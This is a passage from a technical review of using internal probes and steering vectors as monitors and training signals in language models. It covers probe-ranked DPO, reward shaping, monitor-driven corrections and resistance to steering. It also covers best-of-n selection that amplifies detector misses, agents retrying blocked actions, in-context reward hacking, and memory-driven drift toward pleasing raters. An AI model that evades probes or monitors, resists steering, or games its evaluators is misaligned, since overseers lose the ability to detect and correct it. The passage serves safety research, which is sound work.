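The probe's score doesn't appear in the gradient, which weights each pair by β·sigmoid(−m). Ranking also discards the size of the difference between the two scores, so a pair with scores of 0.05 and 0.90 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 0.48 and 0.52. The developer can drop close pairs, but the loss can't distinguish them from pairs with widely separated scores.

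In the simplest version, the developer samples all the answers and uses the probe to rank them in pairs before training begins. The probe reads only the starting model's activations, so later changes in the activations can't affect the labels. Training can reinforce only the probe errors already in those labels, but these still matter because a toxic answer with a mistakenly low toxicity score can become the preferred one. Reinforcement learning samples and scores new answers after each update, so it can also find and reinforce probe errors that no earlier answer exposed.

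### Filtering and the exponential tilt

Filtering uses the probe before training starts. The developer scores each example and removes those above a threshold, then trains on the rest as usual. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, relate this to reward shaping, which is the practice of subtracting a score from the reward. They start from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, with π0 as the starting model:

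π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(r/β)

They call this an exponential tilt of the starting model. Replacing r with r − λs, where s is the probe's score, gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(r/β) exp(−λs/β)

Only the last factor depends on the probe. Bhalla and colleagues treat s as the logarithm of a classifier's score c for the unwanted concept, so the factor equals c^(−λ/β). If the original reward favoured answers partly because they showed the concept, this factor divides that part out. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the concept.

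Filtering multiplies each example's probability in the data by 1 if the developer keeps it and by 0 otherwise. When the examples are the starting model's own answers, this is the same as tilting with a reward of minus infinity for flagged answers and zero for all others. The table applies both methods to the three replies from before. The tilt uses a reward of −p with β = 0.2, and the filter removes replies that score above 0.5. In the last column, both toxic replies also earn a bonus of 0.2, perhaps because users respond to them more.

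| Reply | Before training | Probe reward | Filter | Probe reward, with a bonus for toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 50% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 63.2% |
| Toxic, detected | 40% | 1.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Toxic, missed | 10% | 16.5% | 16.7% | 34.3% |

Both methods cut total toxicity from 50% to about 17%, but the probe misses nearly all the toxicity that remains. Without the bonus, the polite reply stays five times as likely as the missed toxic one, but with the bonus it is less than twice as likely, because the missed toxic reply now gets a higher reward than the polite one. This is the evasion incentive described earlier, arising here without any gradient through the probe.

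The same correction can go inside the DPO loss, which becomes −log sigmoid(m + λΔs), where Δs is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's. At the start of training m is 0, so without the correction every pair has a weight of 0.5. This form of reward shaping works much like a soft filter. With λ = 1, it lowers the weight to 0.05 for a pair with Δs = 3, because the concept already accounts for the preference, and raises it to 0.95 for a pair with Δs = −3.

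Reward shaping can also do more than a filter, which can only remove what the data would have taught. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci, a public preference dataset, made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Of the several remedies they tried on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Raising λ strengthened the effect.

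Both methods worked well against excessive formatting, another habit that models picked up from Dolci. Filtering worked best when it removed individual tokens rather than whole examples. But targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced tables and emoji as well. The tilt formula treats concepts as statistically independent, but a linear probe for one format seemed to respond to elaborate style in general. Results were weaker for narrow habits such as flattering users who propose dubious physics, where even the best method produced no statistically reliable reduction.

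Filtering training data does little when no single example shows the behaviour. Fel and colleagues studied a case in which DPO made OLMo-3-7B more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected to it. A language-model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training data. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked as most sycophantic helped only slightly, and reward shaping did little better than training with a lower learning rate.

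The researchers succeeded by penalising how much the model's preference between two answers depended on the sycophancy direction, rather than penalising the presence of sycophancy in the activations. This kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved most of the gains on benchmarks. The AUC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly.

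### Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment

Wehner and Fritz tried both a loss penalty and probe-ranked preferences on a version of the small model Gemma-3-1B without safety training. For DPO, they sampled five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, formed one pair per comment, and used 70% of the pairs for training. They ranked the replies with a text classifier in one condition, a single probe in another, and the average output of ten probes in a third.

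To test the loss penalty, the model was fine-tuned for one pass over 10,000 comments. This simulates a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered social media without becoming more toxic. One run had no penalty, one used a single probe, and one rotated through ten probes, one at a time.

They then counted toxic replies to 100 new comments and measured the AUC of the training probes, the held-out probes and probes retrained on the finished model. Before training, 22% or 23% of replies were toxic.

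| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

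All three DPO runs reduced toxicity, and the probes remained accurate in the two that used them. The model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text almost equally well in all conditions. The penalty had a much smaller effect, only limiting the increase in toxicity from training on toxic comments.

Many of the differences are too small to interpret. Each condition had only one run, and the gap between 11% and 14% toxicity is three replies out of 100. Sampling error alone gives the 14% figure a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 22%. The comparison also favours the text classifier, because that classifier both ranked the training pairs for its own condition and counted the toxic replies at the end.

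Surprisingly, probes lost more accuracy when the text classifier ranked the pairs than when the probe did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that because DPO requires the model to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones, ranking by a probe rewards the model for keeping the features the probe reads. The DPO gradient gives this explanation limited support, because the model receives only pairs of texts, and training would be identical if the classifier and the probe chose the same pairs. A weaker version is still possible, in which probe-ranked pairs differ more clearly in the property the probe measures and learning from them helps preserve it.

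Preference training can leave a probe intact even when a text judge, rather than the probe, ranks the answers. Fel and colleagues ran DPO with preferences from a text judge of harmfulness, and the original probe's AUC went from 0.87 to 0.86 in Mistral and stayed at 0.87 in Llama. Training on the judge's top-ranked answers also left it at 0.87 in both models. These were single runs on larger models and a different property, so they don't rule out that ranking by text damaged the toxicity probe in Gemma.

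Another possible explanation is that the same classifier supplied both the training signal and the labels for measuring AUC. Training against it may have removed the replies it rated most clearly toxic and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to rank. Labelling the replies with a second classifier, over several runs, would test this.

The results for the loss penalty fit the gradient formula better. The penalty pushes activations along the training probe's w, and the weight vectors of different probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. If two probes have weight vectors of equal length, a push along one therefore changes the other's score by about a quarter as much. With the one-probe penalty, AUC was 0.032 lower for the training probe and 0.010 lower for the held-out probes than in the run without a penalty. Retrained probes showed no drop in AUC. Direct pressure would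 produce this pattern, but one run can't establish that it was the cause.

Wehner and Fritz also believe that the penalty lowered the scores of toxic and harmless texts together, which would mostly preserve the texts' ranking. A developer who used such a probe to trigger refusals would need a lower threshold after training.

In separate tests with ten probes, raising the penalty strength λ from 1 to 1,000 left toxicity between 32% and 42%, with no steady trend, compared with 40% without a penalty. One reason may be that the penalty applied to activations averaged over a whole batch of other people's comments, while the test counted toxic replies that the model wrote itself.

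Toxicity is also easy to judge from text, so these experiments don't test the cases where a probe would be most useful, such as deception that leaves no trace in the answer. Wehner and Fritz couldn't tell whether probe-ranked DPO had removed the toxic processing inside the model or only stopped it from affecting the reply.

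## What happens when the same signal is used at runtime and in training?

Few studies use the same internal signal both at runtime and in training on the same model. The most detailed is *Features as Rewards*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in February 2026. Its method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), uses probes to detect false claims as a model writes, then uses further probes during training to reward the model for correcting those claims well. Other studies add the same steering vector to a model either at runtime or during training, and the two uses can have opposite effects.

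### Hallucination probes as monitor and reward

Goodfire's researchers gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT prompts that call for long factual answers in fields such as law, medicine and biography. A typical answer contains about 65 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out these claims and checked them by web search, and the researchers used its results as training labels for two monitoring probes. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends. The other uses Gemma's activations across the claim to estimate the probability that it is false.

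When that probability reaches 0.7, the software prompts Gemma in a separate context to keep the claim, correct it or retract it. With inline correction, the software inserts the result into the answer and Gemma continues from there. In one answer about a US Supreme Court case, Gemma described a raid on a logging operation and then added that no such raid had taken place.

Two more probes score the corrections and retractions to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The maximum reward is 0.95 for a correction and 0.65 for a retraction, because admitting doubt is easier than supplying the right fact. The starting version of Gemma also checks that each correction or retraction is readable and specific, and those that fail receive no reward or a small penalty.

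The reward probes read a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the trained model's text. A given text therefore gets the same score throughout training, so the reward is fixed, as the score-function derivation assumes. Detaching the score isn't enough, because a detached probe on the model in training still reads activations that change with each update, as Fel and colleagues point out. With a frozen copy, the model can raise its reward only by writing different text. In their harmfulness experiments, rewards from a frozen copy produced less harmful models than continuously updated probes did at the same level of usefulness. The trained models were also easier to monitor.

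### Where the 58% reduction comes from

*Features as Rewards* reports that the full system reduced false claims by 58% when the best of 32 candidate corrections was inserted each time. Training accounted for only part of that reduction, lowering false claims per answer from 17.5 to 15.8, or by 10%. The trained and untrained models made almost the same number of claims in total, so the trained model had not simply become less specific.

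Inserting corrections lowered the number of false claims per answer from 17.5 to 9.6, mainly because Gemma made fewer errors once its answer contained a correction. The corrections also resolved 3.1 of the remaining false claims. But the monitor flagged some true claims too, and Gemma wrongly changed or retracted 0.9 of these per answer. Counting those as errors leaves 7.4 per answer, 58% below the original number.

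The table gives the same breakdown for other versions of the system, in percentage points calculated from the published counts.

| System | Changed policy | In-context effect | Direct correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, corrections inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
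| Trained model, best of 32 corrections inserted | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

The two totals of 31 don't mean that monitoring and training work equally well, because 21 of the trained model's 31 points come from corrections that the probes triggered at runtime and that never appeared in the answer. Someone who read only the answer would see a 10% improvement. Most of the 58% therefore depends on the monitor still running after training.

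A closer comparison uses the reward probes alone. When the monitor caught a false claim, the untrained model resolved it 17% of the time with a single attempt. Using the reward probes to pick from 256 attempts raised this to 34%. Training with the same probes raised it to 52% with a single attempt, and picking from 32 attempts after training added only 3 points. Selection can only choose from corrections that the untrained model already produces, whereas training can make good ones more common. The comparison isn't exact, because the training reward also included the checks for readability and specificity.

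The gain seems to depend on reinforcement learning, not just on the labelled data. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma on the examples used to train the reward probes. In the one run they evaluated, the model made as many false claims as before fine-tuning. With corrections inserted, the total reduction in false claims was 39%.

Training also made Gemma defer to the monitor. When the monitor flagged a true claim, the untrained model kept it in 29% to 44% of cases, but the trained model almost never did. The reward rules give credit only for good corrections and retractions, so training did not encourage Gemma to keep flagged claims. About 85% of the flags were right, which limited the damage here, but the same habit would do much more damage with a less accurate monitor.

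### Did the probes still work after training?

The researchers tested whether training had broken the reward probes by using them to choose among 32 corrections. The chosen corrections resolved 55.3% of the false claims that the monitor had caught when the probes ran on the trained model's own activations, and 55.5% when they ran on the frozen copy's. At their fixed threshold, the monitoring probes caught nearly the same share of false claims in the untrained model's answers (62%) as in the trained model's (61%).

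This agreement is good evidence against one form of evasion, in which the trained model gets a misleading score by representing the same text differently. It can't rule out false corrections worded so that the probes score them as good ones, because these would also score highly with the frozen copy, and the two ways of choosing would still agree.

Only a check on the text itself can detect that problem. When Gemini graded the corrections using search, the trained model had correctly fixed 17% of the caught claims in a single attempt, up from 4%, so the gain was not just a higher probe score. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so an error common to the labels and the grades would go unnoticed. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk. They acknowledge that training beyond the 360 updates they used might lead to evasion.

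### Adding a vector while the weights learn

Developers can add the same steering vector to a model at runtime or during training. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations while fine-tuning on examples that show the trait, then remove the vector before the model is used. Although the vector promotes the trait at runtime, adding it during training can leave the model with less of the trait than it would have had otherwise.

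Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested both uses on three Qwen3.5 base models from Alibaba. For each model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The vector was the direction that differed most between flattering and independent answers to the same 1,400 prompts.

Adding the vector to the finished 2B model made 88% of its independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 57% of its sycophantic answers independent. The researchers then trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. Adding the vector during this training made the models less sycophantic once it was removed. In the largest model, 35B-A3B, sycophancy was about 33%, compared with 86% after training without the vector. Subtracting the vector during training left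 the models more sycophantic.

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple formula. Let a be how far the model's own activation extends along the vector, with a₀ its value before training and t the value that best fits the training examples. If developers add β units of the vector, training minimises

J(a) = (w/2)(a + β − t)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²

Here w is the weight on fitting the examples and ρ is the resistance to moving away from the starting point. The minimum is at

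a* = [w(t − β) + ρa₀] / (w + ρ)

Suppose a₀ = 0, t = 4, w = 3 and ρ = 1. Ordinary training raises a from 0 to 3. If the vector adds β = 2 during training, the weights only need to supply the rest, and a settles at 1.5. The total is then 3.5 with the vector present and 1.5 after it is removed. With β = −2, the weights compensate for the subtraction, and a ends at 4.5. Adding 2 units to the untrained model at runtime would raise the total from 0 to 2.

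The formula is a simplification, but the experiments support its prediction about the sign of β. Models trained with the vector subtracted were more sycophantic than those trained with it added. Averaged over three modest strengths, the gap was 37 percentage points at 2B, 7 points at 9B and 41 points at 35B. Random directions from the same autoencoders gave gaps of at most 15 points. But at higher strengths in the 35B model, some random directions reduced sycophancy as much as the chosen one, so a large reduction alone doesn't show that the vector worked by supplying sycophancy.

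The formula also predicts that a large enough β can push the trait below its starting level. With β = 6, a settles at −1.5, because the vector supplies more of the trait than the examples contain and training offsets the excess. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on malicious answers. At the main strength used, the vector raised the starting loss on these answers from 3.70 to 3.97, although it should have lowered the loss if it only made the answers easier to fit. It also reversed the gradient's push along the vector. The model trained with the vector scored 33 out of 100 for malice, compared with 92 for the model trained without it. When a model already had the trait, further training with the vector left its score 61 points lower than further training without it.

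This reversal is only part of the explanation. In shorter runs, Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that lay along the vector. The malice score rose from 24 to 43, still far below the 90 reached without protection.

### Side effects of steering at runtime and in training

Chen and Arditi, who helped develop persona vectors (difference-of-means vectors for character traits), compared the side effects of using one at runtime and in training in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, which raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They used a hallucination vector to bring the hallucination score back to its original level, either by subtracting the vector at runtime or by adding it during fine-tuning.

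| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% | Comparison level |
| Vector subtracted at runtime | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 79% | Largely unchanged |

Chen and Arditi argue that new facts and invented ones are similar for the model because both fall outside what it originally learned. Subtracting the vector whenever the model answers could therefore suppress both. Adding it during training leaves later answers unsteered, which probably explains why the model kept more of the new facts. The result favours training, but it comes from one model and one kind of task.

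MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is also a poor measure of safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added persona vectors while training three models, then tested how the models refused harmful requests. The hallucination vector affected refusal more than hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark from 72% to 4%, while the hallucination score was still 77%. Much of this reduction may have been repair, because the hallucination training examples seem to have damaged refusal. Without steering, the success rate was 72% after training on those examples but 20% after training on sycophantic ones.

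The sycophancy vector had smaller, inconsistent effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests succeeded more often on one benchmark (11.9%, up from 8.2%) and less often on another (about 6.5%, down from 8.5%). Tang and colleagues ran each condition once and didn't test refusal under runtime steering. They also steered the original models at runtime, not the fine-tuned ones, so their results can't show whether using a vector is safer at runtime or in training.

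Wang and colleagues likewise found that less sycophancy didn't reliably mean more refusal. Compared with ordinary sycophantic training, adding the vector lowered sycophancy by 43 points in the 2B model but also lowered refusal of plainly worded harmful requests by 7 points. In the 35B model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points and refusal rose by only 1.7 points.

The results were better when each harmful request ended with emotional pressure, such as an appeal not to disappoint the user. Ordinary sycophantic training had cut refusal of these requests by 28 points in the 35B model, and training with the vector at a higher strength restored 26 of them. The 9B model regained 14.5 of the 25 points it had lost. The 2B model had lost only 8 points and gained 18, so it refused more often than before any training. Wang and colleagues describe some of the training settings behind these gains as exploratory,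 so the exact size of the recovery needs confirmation.

RLFR had its own side effects. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, but inserted corrections derailed about 3% of answers. In the court case example, Gemma later retracted its claim to know of the case at all, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

### Cost and durability

Probes made RLFR's training affordable. Computing rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800, while Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,000 by the researchers' estimate. The estimate excludes the one-time cost of using Gemini to label data for the probes. At runtime, most of the added computation goes to generating text for corrections. The best version of the system generates 32 candidates for each flagged claim and allows up to 30 corrections per answer. The trained model's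 own answers improve by 10% without this extra generation.

Preventative steering also adds no computation at runtime. But developers can't adjust the trained change or switch it off between requests, as they can with a runtime vector.

Steering during reinforcement learning can also improve a model more than steering it at runtime. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) used steering to vary the answers that a small Qwen3 model tried during training. The trained model averaged 30.3 on maths without runtime steering, compared with 25.5 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Steering the ordinarily trained model at runtime raised its score only to 25.8. The formula for sycophancy doesn't apply here because the model learned from steered answers instead of compensating for a vector during fine-tuning.

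It is less clear how long trained changes last. Wang and colleagues call their effect persistent because it remains after the vector is removed, but they make no claim about further training. Later fine-tuning the model on new sycophantic examples without the vector might bring the trait back.

Training with a vector can also make that vector less useful at runtime. Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal by steering models along a refusal vector during DPO on the Dolci dataset. They steered on the preferred answers, some of which complied with harmful requests. When they later added the refusal vector at different strengths, it had less effect on the model trained with steering. A vector recomputed from the trained model also had less effect, though the drop was smaller. This suggests that the refusal direction had moved and that later layers responded to it less.

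Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the data and the steering conflicted, so training favoured weights that got around the vector. Adding the refusal vector to the rejected answers, which included refusals of harmful requests, worked better. The vector could then account for those refusals, so there was less pressure in training to make the model refuse less. The vector also kept more of its effect at runtime.

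## Do models resist runtime interventions without further training?

When Bhalla and colleagues steered models during training, the weights could change in ways that weakened the vector's effect. Steering only a finished model avoids this because its weights stay fixed, so it can't learn from the intervention. But those weights may already produce behaviour that counteracts the intervention.

A runtime intervention can fail for several reasons. In present resistance, the model's existing computation undoes part of the effect. In detector error, a probe or other scorer scores a bad output as good. In learned evasion, an incentive to evade has already changed the weights or other persistent state, such as stored instructions.

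### Recovery while steering continues

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models already resist steering. They gave five models 38 questions that required explanations, on subjects from maths to housekeeping, and steered the models off topic as they answered. At every token, the researchers added a sparse autoencoder direction for an unrelated topic. They set the strength of each direction so that the model's first attempts would average about 30 out of 100, compared with 88 to 92 for unsteered answers.

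Occasionally a model stopped mid-answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again while the steering continued. The researchers call such successful recovery endogenous steering resistance (ESR). Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer wherever the text explicitly restarted and scored each attempt. The ESR rate is the share of all steered answers in which the model restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

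Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The ESR rate was below 1% in the other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Gemma-2. None of the models restarted in 7,892 unsteered answers, so the steering must have caused the restarts. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It wrote about standing and lying down, restarted, and improved its score from 0 to 75. The second attempt contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

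The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses silent recovery. It also depends on the steering strength, because weak steering leaves little to correct and very strong steering produces gibberish. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised its ESR rate to 14.8%. Five models were too few to tell whether size, architecture or training explains why this model recovered most often.

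### What produces the restart?

To find sparse autoencoder features linked to recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared activations for questions paired with their own answers and with answers to other questions, which yielded 26 features. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity gave an ESR rate of 4.2%, not significantly different from the original. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recovery still occurs without them. About half were more active when the answer matched the question, so as a group they don't simply detect off-topic answers.

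Another experiment suggests that a model can restart its answer without detecting the steering vector. The researchers took the off-topic openings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Comparable steered answers restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a restart less likely to improve the answer.

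It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the vector is still active. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 without a helpful opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering, and 54.5 after real restarts. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. Some of the rest may be a selection effect, because ESR counts only successful restarts, while the comparison texts were not filtered this way.

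Llama already shows a weak form of resistance to steering. Nothing in the experiments suggests that training had rewarded the model for defeating steering vectors. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the same behaviour could protect a model from malicious steering or interfere with steering meant to make it safer. They didn't test vectors for properties such as honesty or refusal.

### Does resistance grow with model size?

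The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author tried to steer them into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave this wrong answer at some steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent first. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so a single vector can't easily override those facts. If so, larger models already resist steering without having to detect it.

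*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a different pattern for features related to refusal. Within the range of strengths tested, steering worked for 73 of 75 features in Gemma-2 9B, compared with 88 of 100 in the 2B model. Both experiments steered at layer 20, which is near the middle of the larger model but late in the smaller one, so size may not explain the difference.

A steering vector's failure to change a model's behavior is weak evidence that the model resists steering, because the method may suit that model badly. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models and found that their effects varied substantially between models.

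### Detecting a vector without resisting it

A model that could detect steering might also learn to counteract it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when a vector had been added to their activations and to name the concept it represented. Before this training, the models reported at most 8.1% of the vectors. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. Llama 3 8B reported only 43.3%. None of the trained models reported a vector when none had been added.

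The ability was narrow. Among vectors computed by other methods, detection ranged from 64% to 96% for those that pointed in similar directions to the training vectors, and was 9% or less for the rest.

Some evidence suggests that models without such training can detect interventions, but it is easy to misread. Researchers commonly add a vector and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering made Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to answer "yes" to this question, but just as much so when asked, for example, whether humans can breathe underwater, so the apparent detection was a measurement error. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested larger open models, mainly a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without fine-tuning. According to Fonseca Rivera and Africa, it found internal signs of detection that the final layers suppressed.

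Models that learned to detect steering vectors well still did not resist them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. In every case, the version trained to detect vectors gave the intended wrong answer more often than the original did, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as successful steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained versions stayed fluent but often gave the wrong answer.

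The training itself also damaged the models. Gemma 2 9B, whose susceptibility to steering increased the most, fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. The experiment shows that a model can report a steering vector without counteracting it. But the damage from training could also have made the models easier to steer, so the experiment doesn't show that detection itself has this effect.

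Training rewarded the models for reporting vectors, not for overcoming them, so this isn't an example of learned evasion either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance would probably need its own training objective, such as answering correctly despite the vector. It is an open question whether a model could learn this and still detect vectors well.

### Selection is also optimisation

Some runtime methods choose between several answers without changing any of them. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a scorer picks the one the user sees. The weights stay fixed, but the distribution of answers users see shifts towards high scores.

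A standard formula limits the size of that shift. Rank all possible answers by score from 0 to 1, so that a randomly sampled answer has a rank u spread evenly over that range. If answers rarely repeat, the best of n has probability density n·u^(n−1). Its KL divergence from the original distribution is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)). Among selected answers, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

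For n = 32, this gives 3.47 − 0.97, or about 2.5 nats, the unit for KL divergence computed with natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though researchers had often treated it as exact. If a model has only two equally likely answers, for example, even always choosing the better one gives a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The bound is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n samples.

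The bound applies to any scorer, so it can't show whether the shift improves the answers. In the earlier example of three replies to a rude comment, suppose the starting probabilities are the same, but the missed toxic reply now scores 0.05, slightly below the polite reply's 0.1. The detected toxic reply still scores 0.9, and the system shows the reply with the lowest score.

| Samples | Polite | Toxic, detected | Toxic, missed | KL divergence | Upper bound |
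|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 66.5% | 6.4% | 27.1% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 43.0% | 0.1% | 57.0% | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 3.4% | 0% | 96.6% | 2.10 | 2.50 |

With three samples, total toxicity falls from 50% to 33.5%. With 32, it rises to almost 97%, because the system shows the toxic reply that the detector misses whenever that reply appears at least once. The model still writes that reply 10% of the time, so the rise comes from selection amplifying the detector's error.

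Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value, just as the top-scoring answer is often one that the scorer overrates. They prove that, under certain conditions, true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as n grows. A developer can therefore search for the best n, but needs some examples with reliable quality scores. The outcome depends on the scorer's errors. In RLFR, best-of-32 sampling did improve corrections.

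*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a robot-control study, reports a small experiment in which a higher score did not lead to better results. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features from a robot policy called Octo-Base as a reward. Without any training, they generated several candidate action sequences and chose those with high internal reward. These sequences scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four simulated episodes. Octo-Base succeeded in all four when run normally, and in three when the researchers used their own sampling procedure without selecting by reward.

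Choosing sequences at random, or by random features, also succeeded one time in four, so the study doesn't show that high internal reward made the robot worse. The features were a poor guide to which actions would succeed, even though they had been associated with success in an earlier small test. The error was in the scorer, and there is no sign that the policy resisted the intervention.

### Trying again in the same session

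An agent whose action triggers a refusal can often try again, which gives the detector more chances to fail even if the agent doesn't adapt. If the detector has a 10% chance of missing each harmful draft, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five different drafts gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The agent can also adapt, because the refusal becomes part of its context and affects what it writes next.

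*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to refusals, though its system uses formal rules instead of a probe to check each tool call, such as a request to change an order, before it runs. Across five Qwen models in simulated customer service, plain denials led to 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions, so agents often repeated a call that had just failed. Denials that named the broken rule and added a hint led to 719 blocked calls for 526 actions. Agents also met the missing requirement and completed the action in 48 cases, compared with 34 after plain denials.

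These recoveries were legitimate. For example, an agent asked the customer for confirmation before trying again. The system checked that the requirement had been met, so new wording alone could not get a call approved. A probe, however, checks only whether activations resemble those in its training examples, so its feedback could lead an agent either to drop the harmful content or to find a version that the probe misses.

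Other work shows that context alone can lead a model to satisfy a faulty check. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results for their code and found that even recent models often changed the code to fit them. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it requires no change to the weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar risk in a system that rewrites prompts and allows three attempts to fix a rejected draft. The rewriting model keeps the whole conversation, so the grader's objections accumulate and later drafts can suit the grader better than the task.

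This adaptation disappears with the context unless the agent is built to preserve it. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *CHIME* (2026) both keep a model's weights fixed and store lessons from earlier tasks in an external memory for use in later ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that accumulated memory alone could weaken an agent's safety or teach it to pursue good ratings at the user's expense. In one illustration, a customer service agent began offering refunds that nobody had requested.

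A system can also adapt to its evaluator through changes to a stored prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt revision that raised a judge model's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Selecting stored prompts or memories that a probe does not flag creates a similar incentive to evade the probe, so a system could learn evasion without any weight update. Training on session logs could then carry that evasion into the weights.

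## What does a model learn from outputs produced under steering?

Developers often train one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher), a practice called distillation. If they steered the teacher with a vector, the student may pick up the vector's effect even though nobody applies the vector to the student. When the answers show the steered behaviour, imitation explains this. For example, a model trained on polite answers becomes more polite. But students can also pick up a vector's effect from text that shows no sign of it.

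### Learning a vector from lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it continued lists of random numbers. They tested seven difference-of-means vectors for styles and moods, including pirate speech, happiness and conciseness, along with three random directions and three directions picked at random from a sparse autoencoder. The steered model wrote 100,000 replies for each vector, and they filtered out any that contained anything besides numbers.

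The student started as an unsteered copy of the same model and learned to predict the teacher's lists. Unlike in preventative steering, the vector was active only in the teacher, so the student had to change its weights to match the teacher's output.

Blank and colleagues checked in four ways whether the student had learned the vector:

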